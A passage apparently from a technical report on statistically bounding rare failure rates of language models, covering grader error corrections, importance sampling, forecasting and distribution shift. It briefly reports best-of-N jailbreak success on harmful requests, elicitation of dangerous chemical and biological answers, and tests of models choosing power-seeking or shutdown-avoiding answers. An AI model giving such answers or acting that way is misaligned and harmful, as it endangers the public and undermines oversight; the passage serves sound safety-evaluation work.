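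In the conventional test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. At those rates, Gemma would fail about 19,500 times in 100,000 similar requests and GPT-OSS about 7,800.

The number of responses can't explain the whole difference between the two tests, because taking more responses makes an average more precise without raising the expected failure rate. Under the study's scoring rules, the deeper test's outcomes would give Gemma a score of about 0.88, and with 270 responses, chance would rarely raise that to 0.978. Something else probably differed between the tests.

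Sampling more responses per prompt reveals more prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing all three of three attempts, but only a 13% chance of passing all of 100. As expected, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deeper test for all four models.

The comparison between models depended heavily on the definition of failure. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Including responses that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request raised the ratio to eleven. Also including gibberish, which made up 6% of GPT-OSS's responses, lowered it to 2.5.

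Models still failed at temperature zero, and raising the temperature didn't always increase the failure rate. In a preliminary test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main test, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8.

Broadwater found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt, so the rates for those 90 prompts were fairly well known, but another 90 prompts might give a different average. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater computed the intervals by resampling whole prompts, which allows for this variation between prompts. Broadwater also warns that shared server conditions may make responses to the same prompt more alike than the simple model assumes.

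A language model, GPT-4o mini, graded all 72,620 responses, and a manual check covered 100 of them. Even if all 100 grades were right, the grader's error rate could be as high as 3%, more than twice the rate of harmful responses from GPT-OSS.

### How grading errors affect a claim

With *s* for the grader's sensitivity and *f* for its false-alarm rate (one minus its specificity), the earlier formula for the flagged rate becomes

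$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The grader will flag 0.59% of outputs, nearly six times the true rate. In 100,000 outputs, it will catch 90 of the 100 failures and flag about 500 acceptable outputs.

False alarms can make a lower bound wrong. A critic who counts those 590 flags as failures would report a rate of "at least 0.55%" when the true rate is 0.1%. An upper bound of 0.63% from the same data would be true, though much higher than necessary.

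If a grader misses failures, a claim that the failure rate is at most some value can be wrong. For example, a grader that catches only half of the failures makes the upper bound about half as high as it should be.

False alarms are much easier to fix than missed failures. In the example above, people could check the 590 flagged outputs and discard the acceptable ones. They would have to search the other 99,410 outputs to find the ten missed failures.

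### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the grader's error rates are known, solving the equation for *p* gives the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the example, it turns the flagged rate of 0.59% back into 0.1%. The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate.

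In practice, the tester has to estimate *s* and *f* by comparing the grader with people on a labelled set of outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. With *n* graded outputs, $m_1$ labelled failures and $m_0$ labelled acceptable outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

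$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

Grading more outputs reduces only the first term. In the example, with 100,000 graded outputs and 200 labelled acceptable ones, the second term is over 400 times as large as the first. The tester would expect one false alarm among those 200, and one in 200 is consistent with a false-alarm rate from 0.01% to 2.75%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.64%.

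Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 human labels. For failures this rare, those labels would be more useful for counting failures directly than for checking the grader. If people labelled 76,000 randomly chosen outputs, they would know the failure rate to within about 0.02 points.

Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling with the same human effort. If the grader is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs, and can grade any number of outputs at no cost, a 90% accurate grader helps only when the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. A 99% accurate grader helps when the rate is between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven language models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough to beat direct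 labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Their correction works well when the rate being measured isn't extreme. They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In a test on Chatbot Arena data, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates had 95% to 99% coverage, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

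### Applying the correction to an upper bound

The approximate variance above is unreliable when counts are close to zero, so a test with no flagged outputs needs a different calculation. One simple method splits the 5% risk of error evenly between the flagged rate *q* and the sensitivity *s*. Because *q* is never smaller than *sp*, dividing a 97.5% upper bound on *q* by a 97.5% lower bound on *s* gives a valid 95% upper bound on *p*.

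Suppose the grader flagged none of 520 outputs and caught 95 of 100 known failures in a separate check. The upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.71% and the sensitivity is at least 88.7%, so the failure rate is at most 0.80%. If the check had only ten known failures and the grader caught them all, the sensitivity could be as low as 69%, and the bound on the failure rate would rise to 1.0%. The false-alarm rate isn't needed, because false alarms can only raise this bound.

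The known failures used to check the grader have to resemble the ones it will grade. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only one failure on average if the true rate were 0.1%, so testers usually have to collect failures some other way, such as from red-team attacks. If those failures are unusually blatant, testers will overestimate the grader's sensitivity and set the upper bound on the failure rate too low.

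*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects the threshold instead of the failure rate. If the grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs, a threshold of 1% for real failures becomes 1.4% for flagged outputs. The method then lowers that threshold to allow for sampling error in both the test and the human-labelled set used to measure the grader's error rates. With 100,000 outputs in the test, and 100 failures and 1,000 acceptable outputs in the labelled set, the threshold would be 1.02%. A model would then usually need a true failure rate below about 0.6% to pass.

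Feng and colleagues say that the method controls the risk of passing an unsafe model even in finite samples. However, their formula estimates the uncertainty from the labelled data, much as the normal approximation does. If the grader catches ten of ten labelled failures, the formula treats its sensitivity as exactly 100%, although ten out of ten only supports a sensitivity of at least 74%. Their main comparison of methods used a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs, so it doesn't show how well the method works for thresholds near 0.1%.

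In that comparison, every practical method was less likely to pass a safe model than a test given the grader's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". It arises because the practical methods have to estimate those rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It has four steps:

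1. The grader checks all the outputs. Suppose it flags 590 of 100,000, or 0.59%.
2. People label a random sample, such as 2,000 of them.
3. The tester compares the two sets of labels on that sample. If the grader flagged 12 outputs and people found two failures, the grader overcounted by ten in 2,000, or 0.5%.
4. The tester subtracts the overcount from the flagged rate, which gives an estimate of 0.09%.

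If $\hat Y_j$ is 1 when the grader flags output *j* and $Y_j$ is 1 when people judge it a failure, the estimate from *m* human labels is

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}}=\hat q-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j).$$

Using the grader increases this estimate's margin of error to roughly 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the two failures in 2,000 that people found on their own. Most of the uncertainty comes from the grader's false alarms, which outnumber the real failures.

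A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI++}}=\bar Y+\lambda(\hat q-\hat q_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the failure rate people found in the sample and $\hat q_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that the grader flagged. A weight of zero ignores the grader, and a weight of one gives ordinary PPI. In the example, the best weight is about 0.15, and using the grader narrows the interval by only 7%.

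Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least about 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For the grader in the example, the squared correlation is about 0.14. It would be 0.84 if 10% of outputs were failures instead of 0.1%, so a grader that works well for common failures may be almost useless for rare ones.

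The choice between PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction depends on where the human labels come from. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that when people label a random part of the test, PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. They also show that, under those conditions, no method is more precise for yes-or-no outcomes than PPI++ with the best weight. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled set than in the test. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works in that case, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

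### When corrections fail

Many researchers check that a model judge's scores agree with human ratings on a small sample, then analyse its scores as if they were human ratings. Arawjo's simulations show that high agreement doesn't justify this. A judge's scores can match human ratings on most outputs and still favour one of the systems. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant but false result.

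PPI also needs enough human labels. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15, which is a minimum for any analysis and far too few to measure rare failures. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), when people labelled 5% of the items, 95% PPI intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time on two benchmarks and 95% on a third. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the usual intervals rely on a normal approximation that is less accurate with few labels, and suggests resampling methods instead.

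Grading more outputs doesn't solve this and can make it worse. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes how coverage can fall when the number of graded outputs grows but the number of human labels stays the same. In one of its experiments, letting model graders reason longer also increased their bias.

Another risk is reusing a grader's error rates, measured on one model's outputs, to correct the results for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

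The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate was 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that also missed the true difference.

Measuring *J* for each model would have given a clear warning in biology, but not in mathematics, where the judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when *J* is low or differs between models. A developer who checked a grader on last year's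 model therefore needs new human labels before using that grader to claim that this year's model is safer.

### Correcting for dependence and grading errors together

Resampling can include both kinds of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones.

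To compute the intervals, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. Each time, they also drew new values for the sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small number of labelled pairs, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. A safety tester could do the same with prompts in place of papers. The method assumes that the grader is equally accurate on all pairs.

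Resampling also can't show how high the failure rate might be when a test has no failures, because every resampled test has none either. In that case, the tester has to either count prompts rather than responses or justify a value for ρ, and also has to use a lower bound on the grader's sensitivity.

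## Making claims about very rare failures

Even with independent trials and perfect grading, a tester needs 299,572 trials without a failure to claim, at 95% confidence, that a failure rate is at most one in 100,000. That would still be a weak claim for a popular product. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. A system with this failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in every billion queries.

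### Why plain sampling runs out

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3*N* trials without a failure to claim that a system will fail less than once on average in *N* uses. The test therefore has to be about three times as large as the deployment it covers. For a service with a billion uses a day, claiming an average of less than one failure a day would take about three billion trials.

Estimating a failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million trials, over thirty times as many as the failure-free test above.

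A developer might manage 300,000 trials if the prompts are short and a program does the grading, though people would have to separate the few real failures from the grader's false alarms. Running that many trials is not feasible for long tasks. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated network attack, so 300,000 attempts could use 30 trillion tokens.

Engineers reached this limit decades ago with aircraft software, where the usual target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that target by testing alone would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could confirm such rates. They also rejected running several separately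 written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes the programs fail independently, which would take an enormous amount of testing to confirm.

The same objection applies to AI systems with several safeguards. If a model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 uses and a filter misses 1% of harmful outputs, multiplying the rates gives one in 100,000. But the filter may do worse on this model's harmful outputs, perhaps because the same unusual wording causes both to fail. To show at 95% confidence that the filter misses at most 1% of these outputs, a tester needs to collect 299 of them and find that the filter catches every one. At one per 1,000 uses, that takes about 299,000 trials, roughly as many as it would take to test the whole system directly. Red-team attacks would produce harmful outputs faster, but the filter may find those easier or harder to catch.

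Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no strong belief about a system's failure rate should give it only about even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already has. With a uniform prior, 300,000 trials without a failure imply a 50% chance that the next 300,000 will also be free of failures, and a 23% chance that the next million will be.

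Self-driving cars pose the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

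### Combining test results with a prior belief

If testing can't provide enough evidence, some of it has to come from elsewhere, such as the system's design or the record of similar systems. A Bayesian prior can include such evidence, but few people have beliefs detailed enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior least favourable to the system among those that fit them.

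Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε, and wants to know whether it is below a threshold $p^*$. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows, and the rest just above the threshold, where a clean test is as likely as it can be for an unacceptable system. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the rate meets the threshold is therefore at least

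$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}.$$

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a version of this method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. An assessor might be 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times safer than the average American driver. The car would then need about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% probability that it is no worse than that driver. For a model whose failure rate must be no higher than one in 100,000, being 90% sure before testing that the rate is at most one in a million would reduce the requirement from 300,000 clean trials to about 83,000.

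The savings depend almost entirely on θ. An assessor who is 50% sure that the car is 100 times safer needs 273 million miles, about the same as without a prior, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. An assessor who is 95% sure doesn't need to test at all. A developer and a regulator may disagree about the prior, as with any informative prior, but here they only have to agree on one or two numbers, and the rest of the distribution can't contain hidden favourable assumptions.

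After a single failure, the least favourable prior would be one that puts the probability θ on a failure rate of zero. The failure rules out that rate, so the favourable belief would no longer support the claim. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state a rate above zero that the system's failure rate is certain not to fall below.

### Importance sampling

Testers can also reduce the number of trials by testing more heavily where failures are more common and then correcting the estimate for this, a method statisticians call importance sampling. For example, if users' requests fall into 100 equally common kinds and a tester suspects that one kind causes most of the failures, the tester can run more trials on that kind and then give its failure rate a weight of only 1% in the overall estimate.

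1. The tester draws 10,000 requests, half from the suspicious kind and half from the other 99.
2. Each request gets a weight, its frequency in the original distribution divided by its frequency in the test. The suspicious kind makes up 1% of the original requests and 50% of the test, so each of its requests has a weight of 0.02. The other requests have a weight of 1.98.
3. The tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of trials. If 50 suspicious requests fail and no others do, the total weight is 1, and the estimated failure rate is one in 10,000.

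In general, if $P(x)$ is the original probability of input *x*, $Q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

This estimate equals the true rate on average, as long as the test can produce every input that might fail. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 trials to produce 50 failures at this rate, so the tester has reached the same precision with a fiftieth of the trials.

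The same method works for the responses to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 responses to each from five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response, but it complied at least once in 10,000 responses with 74% of them. Sampling this many responses takes a lot of computation, so they sampled instead from an altered copy of the model that complies more readily, and weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it.

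For most requests, the weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 responses, a sample in which plain sampling would have a 5% chance of producing any failures. This supports a point estimate for a particular request, but small changes in wording could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues conclude that the rate for one request is a poor predictor of the failure rate in deployment.

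### Learning where the failures are

Testers usually don't know in advance which inputs to concentrate on, so Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find them. They tested three models on templates for school mathematics problems, in which names and numbers can vary, with about 100,000 versions of each template. Each model answered each version several times, and they counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong.

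The method starts by drawing every value of each variable equally often. After each round, it takes only the failures, weights them as in importance sampling, and calculates how often each value appears among them. It then moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten rounds, it draws mostly inputs that tend to cause failures, and the tester uses the weighted formula to estimate the failure rate.

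This works because the failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved a single fraction, 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Taking a majority over more answers removed random slips, and the remaining failures were even more concentrated.

For Gemini on that template, the method needed 156 times fewer trials than plain sampling for an equally narrow interval, by far the best result. With the largest number of answers per vote and a tenth of the draws taken from the original distribution, the median reduction over 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of 4.6, and the second-largest was a factor of 17. One combination showed no reduction. Each trial also required up to 24 answers for the majority vote.

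Kim and colleagues reported only settings in which 98% to 100% of their 99% intervals contained the true rate. They could check this because they had run the models on the whole set of inputs and knew the rate almost exactly. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings this way, so some of the savings may be harder to achieve in practice.

The estimates were precise enough to distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b (0.0614% compared with 0.0254%). Kim and colleagues suggest extending the approach to safety guardrails. That would require a large set of prompts with known frequencies, and failures that cluster around features the search can vary.

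### What a clean guided search can rule out

The savings above concern estimates of failures that the search has found. For an at-most claim, guided search can be worse than plain sampling. Suppose a share λ of the draws comes from the original distribution and the rest from inputs that the tester suspects. If the true failure rate is *p*, each draw has at least a λ*p* chance of finding a failure, so the chance that *n* draws find none is at most $(1-\lambda p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about

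$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{\lambda n}.$$

With a million clean draws and λ at 10%, the failure rate is at most about one in 33,000. A million clean draws from the original distribution would have given a bound of about one in 333,000. The guided draws can't lower the bound unless the tester knows something about where the failures are, since all the failures could be in places the guided search never reaches.

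The loss of coverage matters even after the search has found many failures. In the example with 100 kinds of request, suppose the other 99 kinds contain a second group of failures that is as common overall as the first, so the true rate is two in 10,000. The 5,000 draws from those kinds have a 60% chance of missing the second group. If they miss it, the tester would report a rate of about one in 10,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. The interval is narrow but excludes the true rate, because the tester calculated it only from the failures the search found.

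Drawing some of the test inputs from the original distribution limits this problem. If a fraction λ of the inputs come from that distribution, no failure can have a weight above 1/λ. This keeps a single surprising failure from dominating the estimate and makes it possible to calculate a guaranteed interval. Ray and Thakkar explain that choosing test inputs well makes importance sampling more precise but doesn't guarantee its coverage, and that most rare-event methods provide only a point estimate or an approximate interval.

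A search also has to find its first failure by chance. The cross-entropy method samples from the original distribution until a failure occurs, so a run with no failures is just ordinary sampling. For combinations with no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues could therefore report the standard exact interval, from zero to 0.00053% at 99% confidence. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because they redrew answers from a stored pool of 16 to 40 per input instead of generating a million new ones.

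### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

A model's probability of failing on each prompt can warn of failures that haven't happened yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. If a test of 1,000 prompts finds no failures but one prompt has a 1% chance of causing one, a larger deployment will probably include prompts with a much higher chance. The paper forecasts the highest probability among the deployment's prompts.

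The argument uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. Averages of large samples tend towards a normal distribution, and under fairly general conditions the maximums of large samples tend towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies to the score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

where *p* is the elicitation probability. If so, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above ψ falls along a straight line when ψ is high. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

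On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, so $-\log p$ has fallen by a third. After two more tenfold increases, each lowering it by another third, the worst prompt in 100,000 should cause a failure about once in 60 attempts, even though a test with one response to each of 1,000 prompts would very likely have found no failures.

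To test this, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale.

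They were better at forecasting the share of prompts that would exceed a given elicitation probability, with typical errors of a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by only five percentage points on average, though they caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how the model behaves in open-ended use.

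These forecasts are point estimates, not upper bounds. In the chemical and biological tests, 34% were too low, so a developer who used them as upper bounds would have been right about two-thirds of the time instead of 95%. The method gives no measure of uncertainty, and a line through ten points can change a lot with a different sample of prompts. It also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The forecasts are still useful for deciding whether to investigate further. For example, a forecast of one failure in 60 attempts is a good reason not to rely on a clean test.

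### Forecasting the effect of repeated attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many harmful requests an attacker could get a model to answer in a large number of attempts. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, as in the beta-binomial model for repeated responses. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded then falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ for large *N*, where α describes how many requests have a success rate close to zero. From results after *n* attempts, the forecast for *N* attempts is

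$$1-(1-\text{success}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts each and α is 0.3, for example, about 80% should succeed within 1,000. Extrapolating instead from each request's success rate over its 100 attempts makes the model look safer than it is, because it sets the rate to zero for every request that hasn't yet succeeded.

The paper compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models and two graders. Using 100 attempts per request, its own method forecast the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the alternative. The forecasts required 15,900 attempts instead of about 159,000.

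However, the failures in this experiment were not rare. The actual success rates after 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%, so the accuracy may not carry over to a model that almost always resists. The beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed. That may be wrong for some requests, which matters more the further the forecast extends.

The result is again a point estimate. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, one of them by six points, so they don't work as upper bounds on the attacker's success. The paper also gives a confidence interval, but it covers only uncertainty in α. It treats the success rate after *n* attempts as exactly known and can't account for a wrong choice of distribution.

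### Lower bounds that need no confidence level

Guided search is much better suited to at-least claims. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who can read these probabilities can find some harmful responses to a prompt and add up their probabilities. The model's true failure rate on that prompt is at least this total, because any harmful responses the search missed would only increase the total.

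*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to guess which partial responses are likely to become harmful, and explores those first. The paper defines harm so that nothing the model writes afterwards can undo it. Once a partial response counts as harmful, the search can therefore add its whole probability to the lower bound on the probability of harm, and stop extending that response. More searching can only raise the bound. If the guesses are bad, the search finds less and the bound is small, but it is still correct.

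In the experiments, plain sampling found no harmful responses within a budget of 1,000 tokens, which left a lower bound of zero and upper bounds between about 4% and 28%. With the same budget, the guided search nearly always found a lower bound above zero. The highest of these was about one in 750,000. The lowest, around $10^{-34}$, prove that the failure is possible but are too small to matter in practice.

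These bounds have no sampling error, so they need no confidence level, but they still depend on the grader. In most of the experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, even if the model refused or gave useless information. Each bound also applies to only one prompt. To get a lower bound across all uses, a tester can multiply the bound for a prompt by the share of uses in which that prompt occurs, but the result will usually be tiny.

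In principle, a tester could use the same idea to get an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of safe responses and subtracting the total from 100%. To show a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, the tester would have to find safe responses whose probabilities add up to at least 99.999%. For open-ended text, that probability is spread over far too many responses to add up.

### Proving part and sampling the rest

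For some conventional programs, proving that whole groups of inputs are safe can cover nearly all the inputs that occur in real use. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor whose fault can occur only when an input is 50 or more, which is true of about 0.57% of inputs in real use. An automated solver can prove that the program handles all smaller inputs correctly. The tester then samples only from the remaining 0.57%, where each trial is 176 times as informative as one drawn from ordinary use.

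Let *w* be the share of uses that the proof doesn't cover. If the overall failure rate must be at most τ, the rate within the uncovered part must be at most τ/*w*, so the tester needs about 3*w*/τ failure-free trials there. For a threshold of one in a billion, plain sampling takes three billion trials. A proof that covers all but one in 1,000 uses reduces this to three million, and one that covers all but one in a million reduces it to 3,000. If the uncovered share is below one in a billion, no sampling is necessary. This method supports a much tighter upper bound, which importance sampling does not, because the proof rules out failures in the places the tester doesn't sample.

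Adding proof to sampling doesn't always narrow the interval. Ray and Thakkar compared their combined method with sampling alone on 126 small programs, and each gave the narrower interval about half the time. The combined method found the exact failure rate for 59 programs, which sampling can never do, but its median interval was six times as wide as sampling's. It works best when failures are rare and confined to a small part of the inputs that the solver can isolate.

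Their software handles only deterministic programs with simple whole-number inputs, and nobody can currently prove that a language model will respond safely to all prompts of a given kind. But a developer can put conventional code around a model. Suppose an assistant can send payments only through a program that rejects any amount over a fixed limit unless a person approves it. If someone proves that the program works, the tester can leave unapproved large payments out of the sampling and concentrate on the smaller ones. To bound the overall failure rate, the tester also needs to know the share of uses that the proof doesn't cover. If that share is ten times as high in deployment as the tester assumed, the upper bound is ten times as high too.

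## Carrying a claim from the test to deployment

A model might fail on every prompt longer than 10,000 words and on no others. If one test prompt in a million is that long, a test of 2,995 prompts will almost certainly include none, and the tester will report a failure rate of at most 0.1%. That is true of the test distribution. But if a law firm uses the model to read contracts and 90% of its prompts are over 10,000 words, the model will fail 90% of the time.

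Kaur states that, in general, all the failures may lie among inputs that hardly ever occur in the test but make up nearly all of deployment. A system could therefore show no failures in the test and still fail close to 100% of the time in use. Raising the confidence level doesn't help. More trials from the same distribution help only if there are enough to include some of those inputs, which takes about three million trials in this example.

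A claim about deployment therefore needs a linking assumption, which is a stated assumption about how deployment relates to the test. Usage logs or a pilot release can support such an assumption, but the test results can't. It has to deal with three kinds of difference:

- the mix of inputs changes, while the system responds to each input as it did in the test;
- the system responds differently to the same input, perhaps because of an update, a new system prompt or evaluation awareness;
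- deployment includes inputs that the test could never have produced.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Let $Q(x)$ be the frequency of input *x* in the test, $P(x)$ its frequency in deployment and $h(x)$ the probability that the system fails on it. The failure rates in the test and in deployment are

$$p_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x),\qquad p_P=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x).$$

The density ratio $w(x)=P(x)/Q(x)$ is how many times more frequent an input is in deployment than in the test. Replacing $P(x)$ with $w(x)Q(x)$ in the second sum shows that if no ratio exceeds *B*, the deployment rate is at most *B* times the test rate:

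$$p_P=\sum_x w(x)\,Q(x)\,h(x)\le B\,p_Q.$$

A claim of "at most 0.1%" on the test becomes "at most 0.5%" in deployment if no input is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test. The confidence level stays at 95% if the limit of five is certain. If the limit is estimated from logs, the tester has to divide the 5% risk of error between the limit and the bound on the test failure rate, for example by using a 97.5% bound for each.

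Another way to limit the shift is through the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of test and deployment that any set of inputs can make up. If this distance is *d*, the failure rate can rise by at most *d*:

$$p_P\le p_Q+d.$$

With a distance of 0.02, the 0.1% becomes 2.1%.

The chi-square divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, weighted by how common each input is in the test. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

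$$p_P\le p_Q+\sqrt{\chi^2\,p_Q(1-p_Q)},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_x Q(x)\,(w(x)-1)^2.$$

A divergence of 1 turns the 0.1% into about 3.3%. The bounds look quite different when failures are more common or rarer:

| Upper bound on the test | Density ratio at most 5 | Total variation distance 0.02 | Chi-square divergence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 2.001% | 0.32% |

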